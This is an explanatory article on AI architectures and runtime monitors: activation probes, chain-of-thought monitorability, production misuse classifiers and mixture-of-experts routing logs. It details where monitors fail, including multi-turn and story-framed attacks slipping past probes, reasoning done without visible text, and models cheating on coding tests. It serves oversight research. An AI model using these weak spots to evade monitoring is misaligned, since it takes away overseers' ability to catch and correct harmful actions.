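# Choosing AI model architectures that are easy to monitor at runtime

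## What a runtime monitor reads and what architecture can change

A runtime monitor is a program or a person that judges a single run of an AI model from the signals the run produces, and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use such monitors because the models increasingly work as agents: they write and run code, browse the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Typically the monitor is itself a language model, which reviews the agent's actions and the text in which the agent plans them, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a research body of the British government.)

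How well this works is usually called monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines it as a monitor's ability to predict some chosen property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. This depends on the monitor as well as the model. If an agent writes out everything it is doing in French, a monitor that can't process French can't monitor the run, even though all the information is there.

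A developer can therefore improve monitoring by building a better monitor or by building a model that gives the monitor more useful information. What a model reveals depends partly on its architecture, meaning which parts it has and which parts feed into which. Engineers fix the architecture before training begins, and training then sets the millions or billions of numerical weights inside it. People who build monitors usually take the architecture as given. Understanding whether other architectures could make monitoring more efficient or reliable, and with what tradeoffs, requires some familiarity with the one nearly everyone uses now.

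### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its only task is to assign each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Each forward pass, in which data goes through all the model's layers once, yields one token, so writing a page takes many hundreds of passes.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how these models process text. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to its numbers. The list between two layers is the token's hidden state, which researchers also call its activations or the residual stream. For example, Gaperon, the language model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers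 Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers.

Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it compares the hidden state only with itself and those of earlier tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and adds a mixture of information from those positions using these weights. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and maps the result back to the original size. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the model's neurons. Ferrando and colleagues describe how each neuron can be seen as a pattern detector with a fixed vector attached. The more strongly its pattern appears, the more of that vector the neuron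 adds to the hidden state.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) condenses all this into one line, here with the indices simplified:

h(new) = h(old) + a + f

where h is the hidden state, a is what attention adds and f is what the feed-forward part adds. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the hidden state of the latest token into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws a token according to those probabilities, which is what people mean by sampling. The new token joins the text and the next pass begins.

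Two features of this layout matter a great deal to a monitor. One is that hidden states are the only channel through which the model's components pass information between layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) spells out. So a monitor with access to every hidden state has, in principle, everything that one part of the network hands to another. (Making sense of it is another matter.)

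The other is that information in this layout only moves upward. What the model works out at layer 20 is available to layer 21 and above, for the current token and later ones, but never to layer 5. To get a result back to the lower layers, the model has to write a token, which re-enters at the bottom. This is why models do better on hard problems when they write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the chain of thought to working memory and argue that any long enough sequence of reasoning steps has to pass through it at some point. The length required depends on the architecture, and *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a way to calculate it. Korbak and colleagues caution that although some of the reasoning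 must appear in the text, the incriminating part might not, and that nothing forces the model to use words with their ordinary meanings. In practice models mostly do, since they learned to write from human text.

### Signals from a single run

A monitor of an ordinary or modified transformer has four kinds of material to work with:

- The inputs and outputs: the prompt, the agent's tool calls and their results, and the final answer.
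- The chain of thought, if the model writes one.
- The hidden states, along with the neuron values inside each layer.
- Choices that the architecture itself makes and can log. In a mixture-of-experts model, each of the relevant layers holds many sub-networks (experts), and a router picks a few of them for each token. The log of those picks is the routing record. A dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, has nothing of the kind.

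These signals differ in how informative they are and who can access them. When Guan and colleagues gave monitors only the agent's actions and answers, the monitors did poorly. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did far better, and those that saw everything usually did best. Hidden states carry still more detail. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) ranks model internals as the most faithful evidence of what a model "believes", but notes that reading them requires inside access and interpretability techniques. Outsiders often can't see even the reasoning text. When *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the major developers, OpenAI's API returned only summaries of it, Google's returned only a cryptographic signature, and Anthropic's could return raw text, a summary or nothing. In practice, then, only whoever runs the model can use a monitor that needs hidden states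 or routing records.

Architecture can add signals to this list or remove them. Adding a router creates a log where none existed. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) covers a family of designs that remove a signal by carrying intermediate reasoning in hidden states, which leaves no directly readable trace of it. Less drastic changes also seem to reduce what a monitor can read. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, which makes writing less necessary. Today's systems keep their memory notes in text that people can read, but Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *Loss of Oversight* that future systems might store vectors instead.

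### Neurons with several meanings

In trained networks, the numbers in a hidden state do not each stand for one thing, so a monitor can't simply watch, say, number 1,207 for signs of fraud. Part of the reason is that one can rotate the output of a purely linear layer, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and leave the model's final output unchanged, so there is no particular reason for the linear layer's individual coordinates to be meaningful. Ferrando and colleagues explain that neurons are better candidates because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which breaks this rotational symmetry.

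Many neurons are nevertheless polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One might fire on both legal citations and recipes. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by assigning features overlapping directions in the space of hidden states. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few features are active at once.

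This lets the model store features efficiently, but it causes crosstalk when a monitor reads them. A reading along the "fraud" direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction is partly aligned with it, and on some inputs these traces can add up to a false alarm. Several proposed architectures are designed to reduce superposition, or to force information through parts that each have one meaning.

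### Judging a run without explaining the model

A monitor needs much less than a full account of how the model works. Interpretability researchers who study a model's circuits want to know which components implement some ability and how, across all inputs. A monitor has to answer one question about one run, often a yes-or-no question, before the agent's next action takes effect. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues also distinguish monitoring from auditing, which looks for bad tendencies in a model before release, and from investigating incidents afterwards.

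This narrower aim loosens the requirements on the evidence. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer, and there is plenty of evidence that chains of thought are often incomplete in this respect. Guan and colleagues argue that faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes. Text that reliably lets a monitor tell harmful runs from harmless ones is useful even if it omits half of the reasoning. The same is true of a routing record or a set of hidden states. An architecture could therefore help a monitor a good deal while leaving the model as a whole almost as hard to understand as before. Even a highly interpretable component is of little use to a monitor if it has no bearing on the property being monitored.

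We can judge a design meant to make monitoring easier by how much compute the monitor uses per token, how often it is right, and whether the signal it reads is part of the computation that produces the output.

### Cost per token

A language model that acts as a monitor has to run its own forward pass over every token it reads, so a capable one can use about as much compute as the model it monitors. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to detect one property from hidden states, needs far less. On a model of Gaperon's size, a simple linear probe on one layer needs only about 4,096 multiplications per token.

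Collecting the hidden states also takes storage and engineering work. Saving all 32 for each token requires 131,072 numbers, or about 262 kilobytes at two bytes each, so a million tokens would fill about 262 gigabytes. Developers of fast inference software have historically had little reason to expose these values, and *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) treats access to them as a new engineering requirement. A compact signal that the architecture already computes, such as a short list of expert numbers, is attractive because it takes much less space to save.

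Developers can also layer monitors from cheapest to most expensive. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system with activation probes at the bottom, then a reviewing model, an investigative agent, automated investigation and finally people. If the bottom layer passes on 1% of the traffic, the reviewer above it can cost a hundred times as much per token as one that reads all the traffic, for the same total bill. This makes the bottom layer's error rates very important.

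### How often the monitor is right

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of harmless runs that it doesn't. Most monitors give each run a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful runs but also flags more harmless ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared statistical methods for setting the threshold and found that calibrating one fixed threshold works well and adds almost no computation, though no threshold can make up for a signal that carries too little information.

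To compare monitors or models by one number, Guan and colleagues use a score they call g-mean2:

g-mean2 = TPR × TNR

On g-mean2, the product of TPR and TNR, a monitor that flips a fair coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its TNR is zero, and one that never flags anything also scores zero. The more familiar F1 score, which combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are correct, can be high for a monitor that flags everything if most test cases are harmful. For a monitor with a TPR and TNR of 0.99 each, g-mean2 is 0.98 regardless of the proportion of harmful cases, while F1 falls steeply as harmful cases become rare. This matters for comparing architectures because two models will rarely misbehave equally often.

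But the proportion of harmful runs, which g-mean2 leaves out, matters a great deal in deployment. Suppose 1 run in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 95% of harmful runs with false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. Its g-mean2 is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, which is a high score. Yet it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each harmful run, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand will be real. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would barely change that share. To get down to one false alarm per harmful run, the false positive rate would have to fall to 1 in 100,000, a thousandfold improvement.

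False positive rates may be lower in deployment than in tests. Guan and colleagues designed many of their test cases to tempt models to misbehave, and they did not calibrate their monitors on ordinary traffic. They expect fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic, and report anecdotally that false alarms from similar monitors have not been a big bottleneck on OpenAI's internal coding traffic.

Before experimenters can score a monitor, they have to know the right answer. This is fairly easy for an impossible coding task, where passing the tests proves that the model cheated. It is harder to tell whether a hint in the prompt swayed the model's answer, so Guan and colleagues run the model with and without the hint and compare. In their example, a model that guesses among four options picks the hinted one 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. If the hint never pushes the model away from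 that option, it must be responsible for at least the 60-point difference. So among the runs in which the model had the hint and chose the hinted option, the hint caused the choice in at least 0.60/0.85, or about 71%. A monitor that flags at least 71% of those runs gets full credit for detection, and one that flags 60% gets 0.60/0.71, or about 0.85. The rule is lenient, since the true share in the example is 94%, but it uses only quantities that experimenters can measure.

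### Whether the signal lies on the path

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the ACL conference on language processing, divides interpretability methods into two kinds. Post-hoc methods analyse a finished model with outside tools, while built-in methods (the survey's word is "intrinsic") put readable parts into the model itself. Under the survey's definition, a method is built-in if its readable components lie on the critical path of computation, so that changing one directly changes the model's output.

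Probes are post-hoc. A probe reads a hidden state that lies on the path, but the pattern it has learned may be one that no later layer uses. Gao and colleagues point out that probing finds correlations without establishing that the model relies on them. Expert choices in a mixture-of-experts model are built-in, since sending a token to a different expert changes the layer's output. Some designs route information through readable concepts and add a side channel to preserve performance. The survey still classes these as built-in, with a loss of fidelity, but the side channel is a greater concern for monitoring than for classification, because a monitor that reads the concepts misses whatever passes through the side channel. A component on the path can also be unreadable, as polysemantic neurons show.

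A signal on the path matters even when a correlation gives good error rates, because those rates were measured on a particular model and set of inputs and may not hold for others. If nearly all the sabotage examples used to train a probe involved deleting files, the probe may have learned to detect file deletion. If users then start asking for more routine clean-up work, its false positive rate might rise from 1% to 3%, and the 1,000 false alarms per harmful run in the example above would become 3,000, with no change to the monitor or the model. The probe would also miss an agent that sabotages a project by editing files. A signal that the model must use to do the harmful thing would be less likely to fail in this way, though it too needs testing on new inputs.

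Changes to the model can do the same damage. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and said that the model could complete a much larger set of tasks with no written reasoning. Training can also break a correlation directly. Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers reward a model for reasoning text that looks harmless, the text may stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions. A monitor that reads the text would then report fewer problems even if the actual number had not fallen.

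## How readable an ordinary transformer already is

Monitors can already get quite a lot of information from an ordinary transformer, and an architecture built for monitoring has to improve on that. In 2026 Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, each published results for probes built to monitor their own large models in use. Their figures show which parts of monitoring now take little compute and which remain hard.

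### Training and running a linear probe

Suppose a developer wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The developer collects example texts, labels each one harmful (1) or harmless (0), and runs them all through the finished model, whose weights stay fixed. At one layer, often near the middle, the developer saves the hidden state h of every token. A linear probe has one weight for each number in h, which together form a vector w, plus a constant b. Its score for a token is

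p = σ(w·h + b)

where w·h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results, and the function σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. The resulting w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score depends on how far h lies along it.

On an 8-billion-parameter model with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, the probe takes roughly 8,000 operations per token, counting both additions and multiplications. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion per token, so the probe adds one part in two million. Reading all 32 layers would take about 262,000 operations, or one part in 60,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports about 377,000 operations per token for an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter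 model, compared with 8 billion for a pass through a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

The monitor then has to turn thousands of token scores into one verdict, which is surprisingly hard to do well. The simplest rule averages w·h over the whole text. But if a 50-token harmful request sits in a 900,000-token prompt, and each of its tokens scores 10 points above normal, the average rises by less than 0.001.

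In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on prompts that hid a harmful request among entire code repositories. The averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens are instead prone to false alarms, because a very long prompt offers hundreds of thousands of chances for a stray high score. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests a design that passes each hidden state through a small neural network, computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens, and takes the highest average. It is no longer strictly linear, but it needs almost the same compute to run as a linear probe.

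The next table compares the averaging probe and this windowed probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a monitor.

| Test by Kramár and colleagues | Averaging linear probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short coding prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
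| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The windowed probe is roughly as accurate as the language model on most of these tests and uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. It does much worse when the harm emerges over several turns or is hidden inside a story. In those cases, there may be no short stretch of text that looks especially bad.

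Training the probe on long prompts also helps, and it gave a slightly lower overall error than the windowed design. But training cost 22 times as much, because the saved hidden states of million-token prompts did not fit in the accelerators' memory.

### What monitors achieve in production

Anthropic's first system, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes, used separate language models to check Claude's inputs and outputs. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38%. In the 2026 system, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks every exchange and sends the most suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to a fine-tuned copy of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges gives 55% of the weight to the probe's score and 45% to the Haiku model's. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged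 0.05% of queries for refusal but did not act on the flags. It used 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's implementation of the earlier design. If that design still cost about as much as in 2025, monitoring now adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

The new system also held up under attack. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, roughly a quarter of the earlier system's rate. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe makes somewhat different mistakes from a monitor that reads text. The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than those of two text classifiers, which is why combining the probe with Haiku helped so much. The hidden states evidently contain usable evidence that a second model reading the same words doesn't detect.

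A probe that runs while the model is still writing needs some care with labels. Cunningham and colleagues had only one label per exchange. If an exchange turns harmful in its last paragraph, ordinary training penalises the probe for scoring the first paragraph as harmless. They therefore average the raw score w·h + b over 16 consecutive tokens, call the result z, and weight the penalty at each position t by

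weight(t) = exp(z(t)) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions)

Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe is hardly penalized for giving a harmless opening a low score. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a large penalty.

Reflection AI instead labelled smaller pieces of agents' transcripts. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used a language model to divide the transcripts into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and trained a probe on more than a million of them. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries a small memory from token to token. At a threshold that flagged at most 5% of difficult but harmless transcripts, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The comparison may favour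 the probe, because its training labels came from the same procedure as the test labels. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe slowed the monitored model's output by 0.6%, though it needed an extra GPU.

That GPU is a reminder that arithmetic is only part of the expense. Serving software processes tokens from many users' requests in one batch and reshuffles the batch at every step, so a monitor has to keep working out whose hidden state is whose. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes a library that does this for the serving engine vLLM. If a probe has to approve each token before the next one, the added delay per step is about

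delay = m × (c + t)

where m is the number of hidden states it reads, c is the time to copy one out and t is the time to score it. On vLLM, making one request wait for its probe stalls every other request in the batch. Even an immediate alarm usually lets at least one more token through. There are also quieter traps: in vLLM's version of the Llama models, the obvious place to read the hidden state actually holds only the feed-forward part's output, and a probe trained on one and run on the other would give meaningless scores without any error message.

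Competent engineers can solve these problems once. The error rates are harder to fix. Kramár and colleagues say the main weakness of probes is shifts between training and deployment data, and report that their improvements did little against attackers who adapt to the monitor. With one harmful exchange in 100,000, as in the earlier example, even a 0.05% refusal rate means about 50 refusals for every harmful exchange. Google's best results came from using the probe for clear cases and sending the rest to Gemini Flash. This gave a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

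Reliability, then, limits this kind of monitoring more than compute does. A new architecture would be valuable if it kept probes accurate on unfamiliar inputs or exposed things that current probes miss, but cutting a probe's compute tenfold would save a developer almost nothing. All three companies' results concern misuse, where the evidence is largely in the user's request, so they don't show how well a probe would detect a model that was itself working against its user.

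### Turning hidden states into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a more open-ended tool. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a single hidden state into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means the description carried more of the hidden state's content.

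In December 2026 this approach became part of a change of strategy. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into understandable components, but now puts more of its effort into work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems with no visible reasoning, the same trend that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar turn away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

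According to Lindsey, translating internal activity into text is turning out to be feasible, and tools of this kind form the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Reconstruction rewards text that lets the second copy recover the numbers, and such text may not be true. Compute is also a serious constraint. Because the describing model starts as a copy of the one it describes, a 100-token description of one hidden state takes about 100 forward passes, which makes describing every token impractical. An architecture whose internal parts already had reliable names might make some of this translation unnecessary.

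### What remains after controlling for confidence

All these tools work only if the hidden states contain the information a monitor needs. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tests this for one kind of information, whether the model is about to make a mistake. It is the most direct study so far of how an ordinary transformer's shape affects what a probe can read.

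A model's output already contains a clue about mistakes. If the most likely next token has a probability of only 20%, the model is unsure, and anyone who can see the probabilities can tell. A probe that predicts errors might simply be picking up this confidence from the hidden state. Carmichael therefore defines observability as what a linear probe can tell about errors beyond what confidence explains, and measures it in four steps:

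1. For each token in a collection of Wikipedia articles, compute the loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from the top token's probability and the overall size of the hidden state. Mark the tokens whose loss was higher than predicted.
3. Train a linear probe on hidden states from one layer to recognise the marked tokens.
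4. On new text, rank the tokens by probe score and by loss, subtract from both rankings whatever the two control variables explain, and correlate the remainders.

The result, ρ, is a partial rank correlation. Zero means the probe adds nothing to the controls. Carmichael treats values up to 0.15 as too weak to count, because untrained probes and probes trained on too little data can reach about that level.

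For the small model GPT-2, the correlation between probe score and loss was 0.514 before the controls and 0.289 after. Across 14 models, the controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, with a range from 44% to 76%. So most of what an error-predicting probe appears to find is available more simply from the output. There is no reason to expect the same reduction for a misuse probe, because a model can be entirely confident while helping with a cyberattack.

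In a stricter test, Carmichael also controlled for the predictions of a small neural network that predicts the loss from the final layer's hidden state. This left a correlation of 0.140 in GPT-2. The middle of the network therefore contains some information about coming errors that this method could not recover from the final layer.

### The Pythia models that lose the signal

Carmichael used Pythia to see whether architecture matters. Pythia is a suite of open models in eight sizes that share their training data, tokenizer and general training procedure. One size also comes in a version trained on the same data with duplicates removed.

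| Pythia model in Carmichael's study | Layers | Attention heads | ρ | ρ with the final-layer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, duplicates removed | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
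| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part) all score about 0.10, and the rest score at least 0.208. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the 1B model falls between the two affected sizes and keeps the signal. Depth or the number of heads alone doesn't explain it either, because models with more of both also keep the signal. Probing other layers didn't recover the signal, and small nonlinear probes recovered only a little of it.

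Carmichael then compared saved copies of the 1B and 1.4B models from ten points in training. Early on, both had a strong signal, with ρ near 0.3. Around step 16,000, both fell below the 0.15 threshold. The 1B model recovered by step 32,000, while the 1.4B model recovered only briefly and ended at 0.106. The 1.4B model's predictions kept improving throughout, and it ended as the better language model. So the 24-layer design can evidently have the signal, but training removes it. It is unknown why this happens in this design and not in the others. Every Pythia model with 24 layers also has 16 heads and vice versa, so comparing them can't separate the effects of layers and heads.

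Three training runs are also weak evidence for a general claim. Carmichael repeated each measurement with seven probes, which shows how much the result varies between probes but not how much it would vary between training runs of the same model. He calculates that if architecture made no difference, the two 24-layer sizes would have a 1 in 28 chance of being the lowest two of the eight. That assumes the configuration was chosen in advance. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also share their numbers of layers and heads, so the chance that the lowest two would be either matching pair is 2 in 28, or about 7%. The version with duplicates removed is a third run with the same result, which strengthens the case somewhat, but it repeats a design already in the sample.

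The pattern is less clear in other model families. Llama 3.2 has a ρ of 0.286 at 1 billion parameters and 0.091 at 3 billion, while Qwen 2.5 stays between 0.21 and 0.28 from half a billion to 32 billion. The results that fit the paper's title least well come from three models that all have 32 layers, 32 heads and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Mistral 7B scores 0.313, Pythia 6.9B scores 0.240 and Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.093. Carmichael accepts that the training recipe affects which designs lose the signal. The evidence supports a weaker claim than "architecture determines observability". Models with the same dimensions can differ threefold in how much a probe can read, and both their shape and their training seem to contribute, so a developer would have to measure each trained model.

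### How much the remaining signal is worth

Carmichael also estimated how many errors such a probe would catch that a confidence monitor would miss, if each flagged 20% of tokens. On question-answering tasks, a probe trained on Wikipedia text caught roughly one error in eight this way. The share was between 10.9% and 13.4% in seven of nine combinations of model and task.

The one-in-eight figure may contain little or no real gain, because a monitor that flagged tokens at random would also catch some errors that the confidence monitor missed. If confidence catches 35% of errors, randomly flagging a fifth of all tokens will catch a fifth of the other 65%, or 13% of all errors. That matches the random baseline Carmichael calculates for GPT-2 on ordinary text, where the real probe caught 14.9%. On the two Llama models that had lost the signal, the probe still caught about 12%. Carmichael did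 not compute random baselines for the question-answering tasks behind the one-in-eight figure. On fluent false statements, the probe did about as well as chance.

So when a model loses observability in Carmichael's sense, a monitor loses only a couple of percentage points of extra catches at this flag rate. A more important open question is whether signals of deception or sabotage disappear in the same models. Probes for those signals have their own problems. Carmichael cites a 2025 deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that scored almost perfectly in tests but sometimes fired when deception was only the topic.

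### The training objective also matters

If training can erase a readable signal, it might also strengthen one. A 2026 forum post reports a small experiment on this. Its author trained small transformers to move around a grid. Each model's input was only the nearby walls and its own moves, so it had to keep track of its absolute position. Some models were trained only to predict the next token, and others were also trained to predict further ahead. The author then froze the models and trained a linear probe to read the position from their hidden states.

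The probe found the exact position about 71% of the time in the ordinary models and about 95% of the time in those trained to predict ahead. A strong nonlinear probe did not close the gap, which suggests that the ordinary models held less information about position, rather than just storing it in a form that a linear probe can't use. The gap widened in models four times larger. Three different predict-ahead objectives gave about the same improvement.

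This is a toy experiment by one person, and the models needed information about grid position to do their task. The author proposes testing the method next on similar facts that an agent must keep track of, such as whether the user has authorised an action or whether an instruction came from a web page, but cautions that the experiment gives no reason to expect hidden goals to become readable. Still, the experiment and the differences between Mistral and Llama complicate any comparison of architectures. If a new design comes with new data or a new objective, a probe's higher accuracy may be due entirely to those changes.

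## What the routing record of a mixture-of-experts model reveals

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model runs only a few of its experts on each token, so it can hold far more parameters than it uses at once. Many developers have adopted this architecture to save compute, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls it the dominant choice for scaling up language models. It also gives monitors an extra signal, the routing record of which experts ran on each token, which the model produces in the course of its normal work. If this record revealed what a model was doing, developers could monitor many existing models with less compute and without redesigning them.

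### How an MoE layer picks its experts

An MoE layer keeps the attention part of a transformer layer and replaces the feed-forward part with several feed-forward networks, the experts, plus a small router. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the standard version. For each token, the layer takes the hidden state x and goes through four steps:

1. The router multiplies x by a matrix W with one row per expert. The result, s = Wx, gives each expert a score.
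2. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one: g(i) = exp(s(i)) / (sum of exp(s(j)) over all experts j).
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the largest weights and skips the rest.
4. The chosen experts process x, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight: y = sum of g(i) × E(i)(x) over the chosen experts.

The layer then adds y to the hidden state, just as it would add the output of an ordinary feed-forward part.

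Suppose a layer has four experts, uses two per token, and computes scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The softmax weights are 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. The first two experts run, and the output is 0.61 times the first expert's result plus 0.22 times the second's. Some models rescale the chosen weights so that they add up to one. The third expert came fairly close to being chosen, but the routing record doesn't show that.

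Each row of W resembles the weight vector of a linear probe, except that nobody labelled what the row should detect. Training produced the row because it helped the model predict text.

Without some correction, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others learn little. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for uneven use. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, give the standard formula:

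penalty = α × N × (sum of f(e) × P(e) over all experts e)

where N is the number of experts, f(e) is the share of tokens in a training batch that go to expert e, P(e) is the average weight the router gives it, and α is a small constant such as 0.01. With 64 experts and one expert per token, perfectly even use gives a penalty of α. Sending everything to one expert gives 64α.

Nothing in router training favors experts that people can understand. Load balancing depends only on each expert's total load. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, point out that the prediction loss scores only the experts that ran, so the router never learns directly how the others would have done. They retrained just the final layer's router in two models, and success rates on competition mathematics changed, which suggests that some of the original picks were poor. Which expert the log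 records for a token may therefore depend as much on accidents of training as on the token's content.

### How much the record holds

Suppose an MoE model has 28 layers, 64 experts per layer, 8 experts per token and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. There are 4,426,165,368 ways to choose 8 experts out of 64, so recording the router's choice takes about 32 bits at each layer, or about 897 bits per token over all 28 layers. Saving one hidden state per layer, at 16 bits per number, takes 28 × 2,048 × 16 = 917,504 bits per token, about a thousand times as much. A developer could also save a record of intermediate size.

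| What the developer saves | Bits per token | Storage per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of the chosen experts | 897 | 112 megabytes |
| Chosen experts with their weights | 4,481 | 560 megabytes |
| Router scores of all experts | 28,672 | 3.6 gigabytes |
| Hidden states | 917,504 | 115 gigabytes |

The 897 bits are an upper limit, which a real log would reach only if every combination of experts were equally likely and the choices in each layer were independent. Some of the log also repeats information already in the text. Lasy and colleagues tried to predict the router's choices from the current token alone, using a table of the experts that each token usually gets. The table gave an F1 score of 0.56 in one layer of OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts per layer, and 0.30 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. Predictors that used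 features of the hidden state reached 0.74 for OLMoE and 0.73 for gpt-oss-20b. So the router's choices reflect context, but in OLMoE the token itself accounts for a good deal of them.

The routing log contains no information that the hidden states lack. The router scores are Wx, so a linear probe on them with weights v computes v·(Wx). This equals (Wᵀv)·x, which is a linear probe on the hidden state x. In the example above, such a probe can use only 64 of the 2,048 dimensions, and logging only the chosen experts discards more information.

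*RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) measured what information remains at each stage. It used 290 pairs of worked solutions from a benchmark of reasoning errors. In each pair, one solution was correct through a given step and the other made its first mistake at that step. MoE models were given the solutions and told to judge that step, and the study tested whether linear probes could use the models' internal values to distinguish faulty steps from correct ones. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a random faulty step scores higher than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5.

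| What the probe by Du and colleagues reads | AUROC across eight models |
|---|---|
| Hidden state entering the router | 0.84–0.92 |
| Hidden state after the MoE layer | 0.83–0.91 |
| Router scores of all experts | 0.80–0.88 |
| Weights of the chosen experts only | 0.69–0.79 |
| Word counts of the step, without any model | 0.74 |

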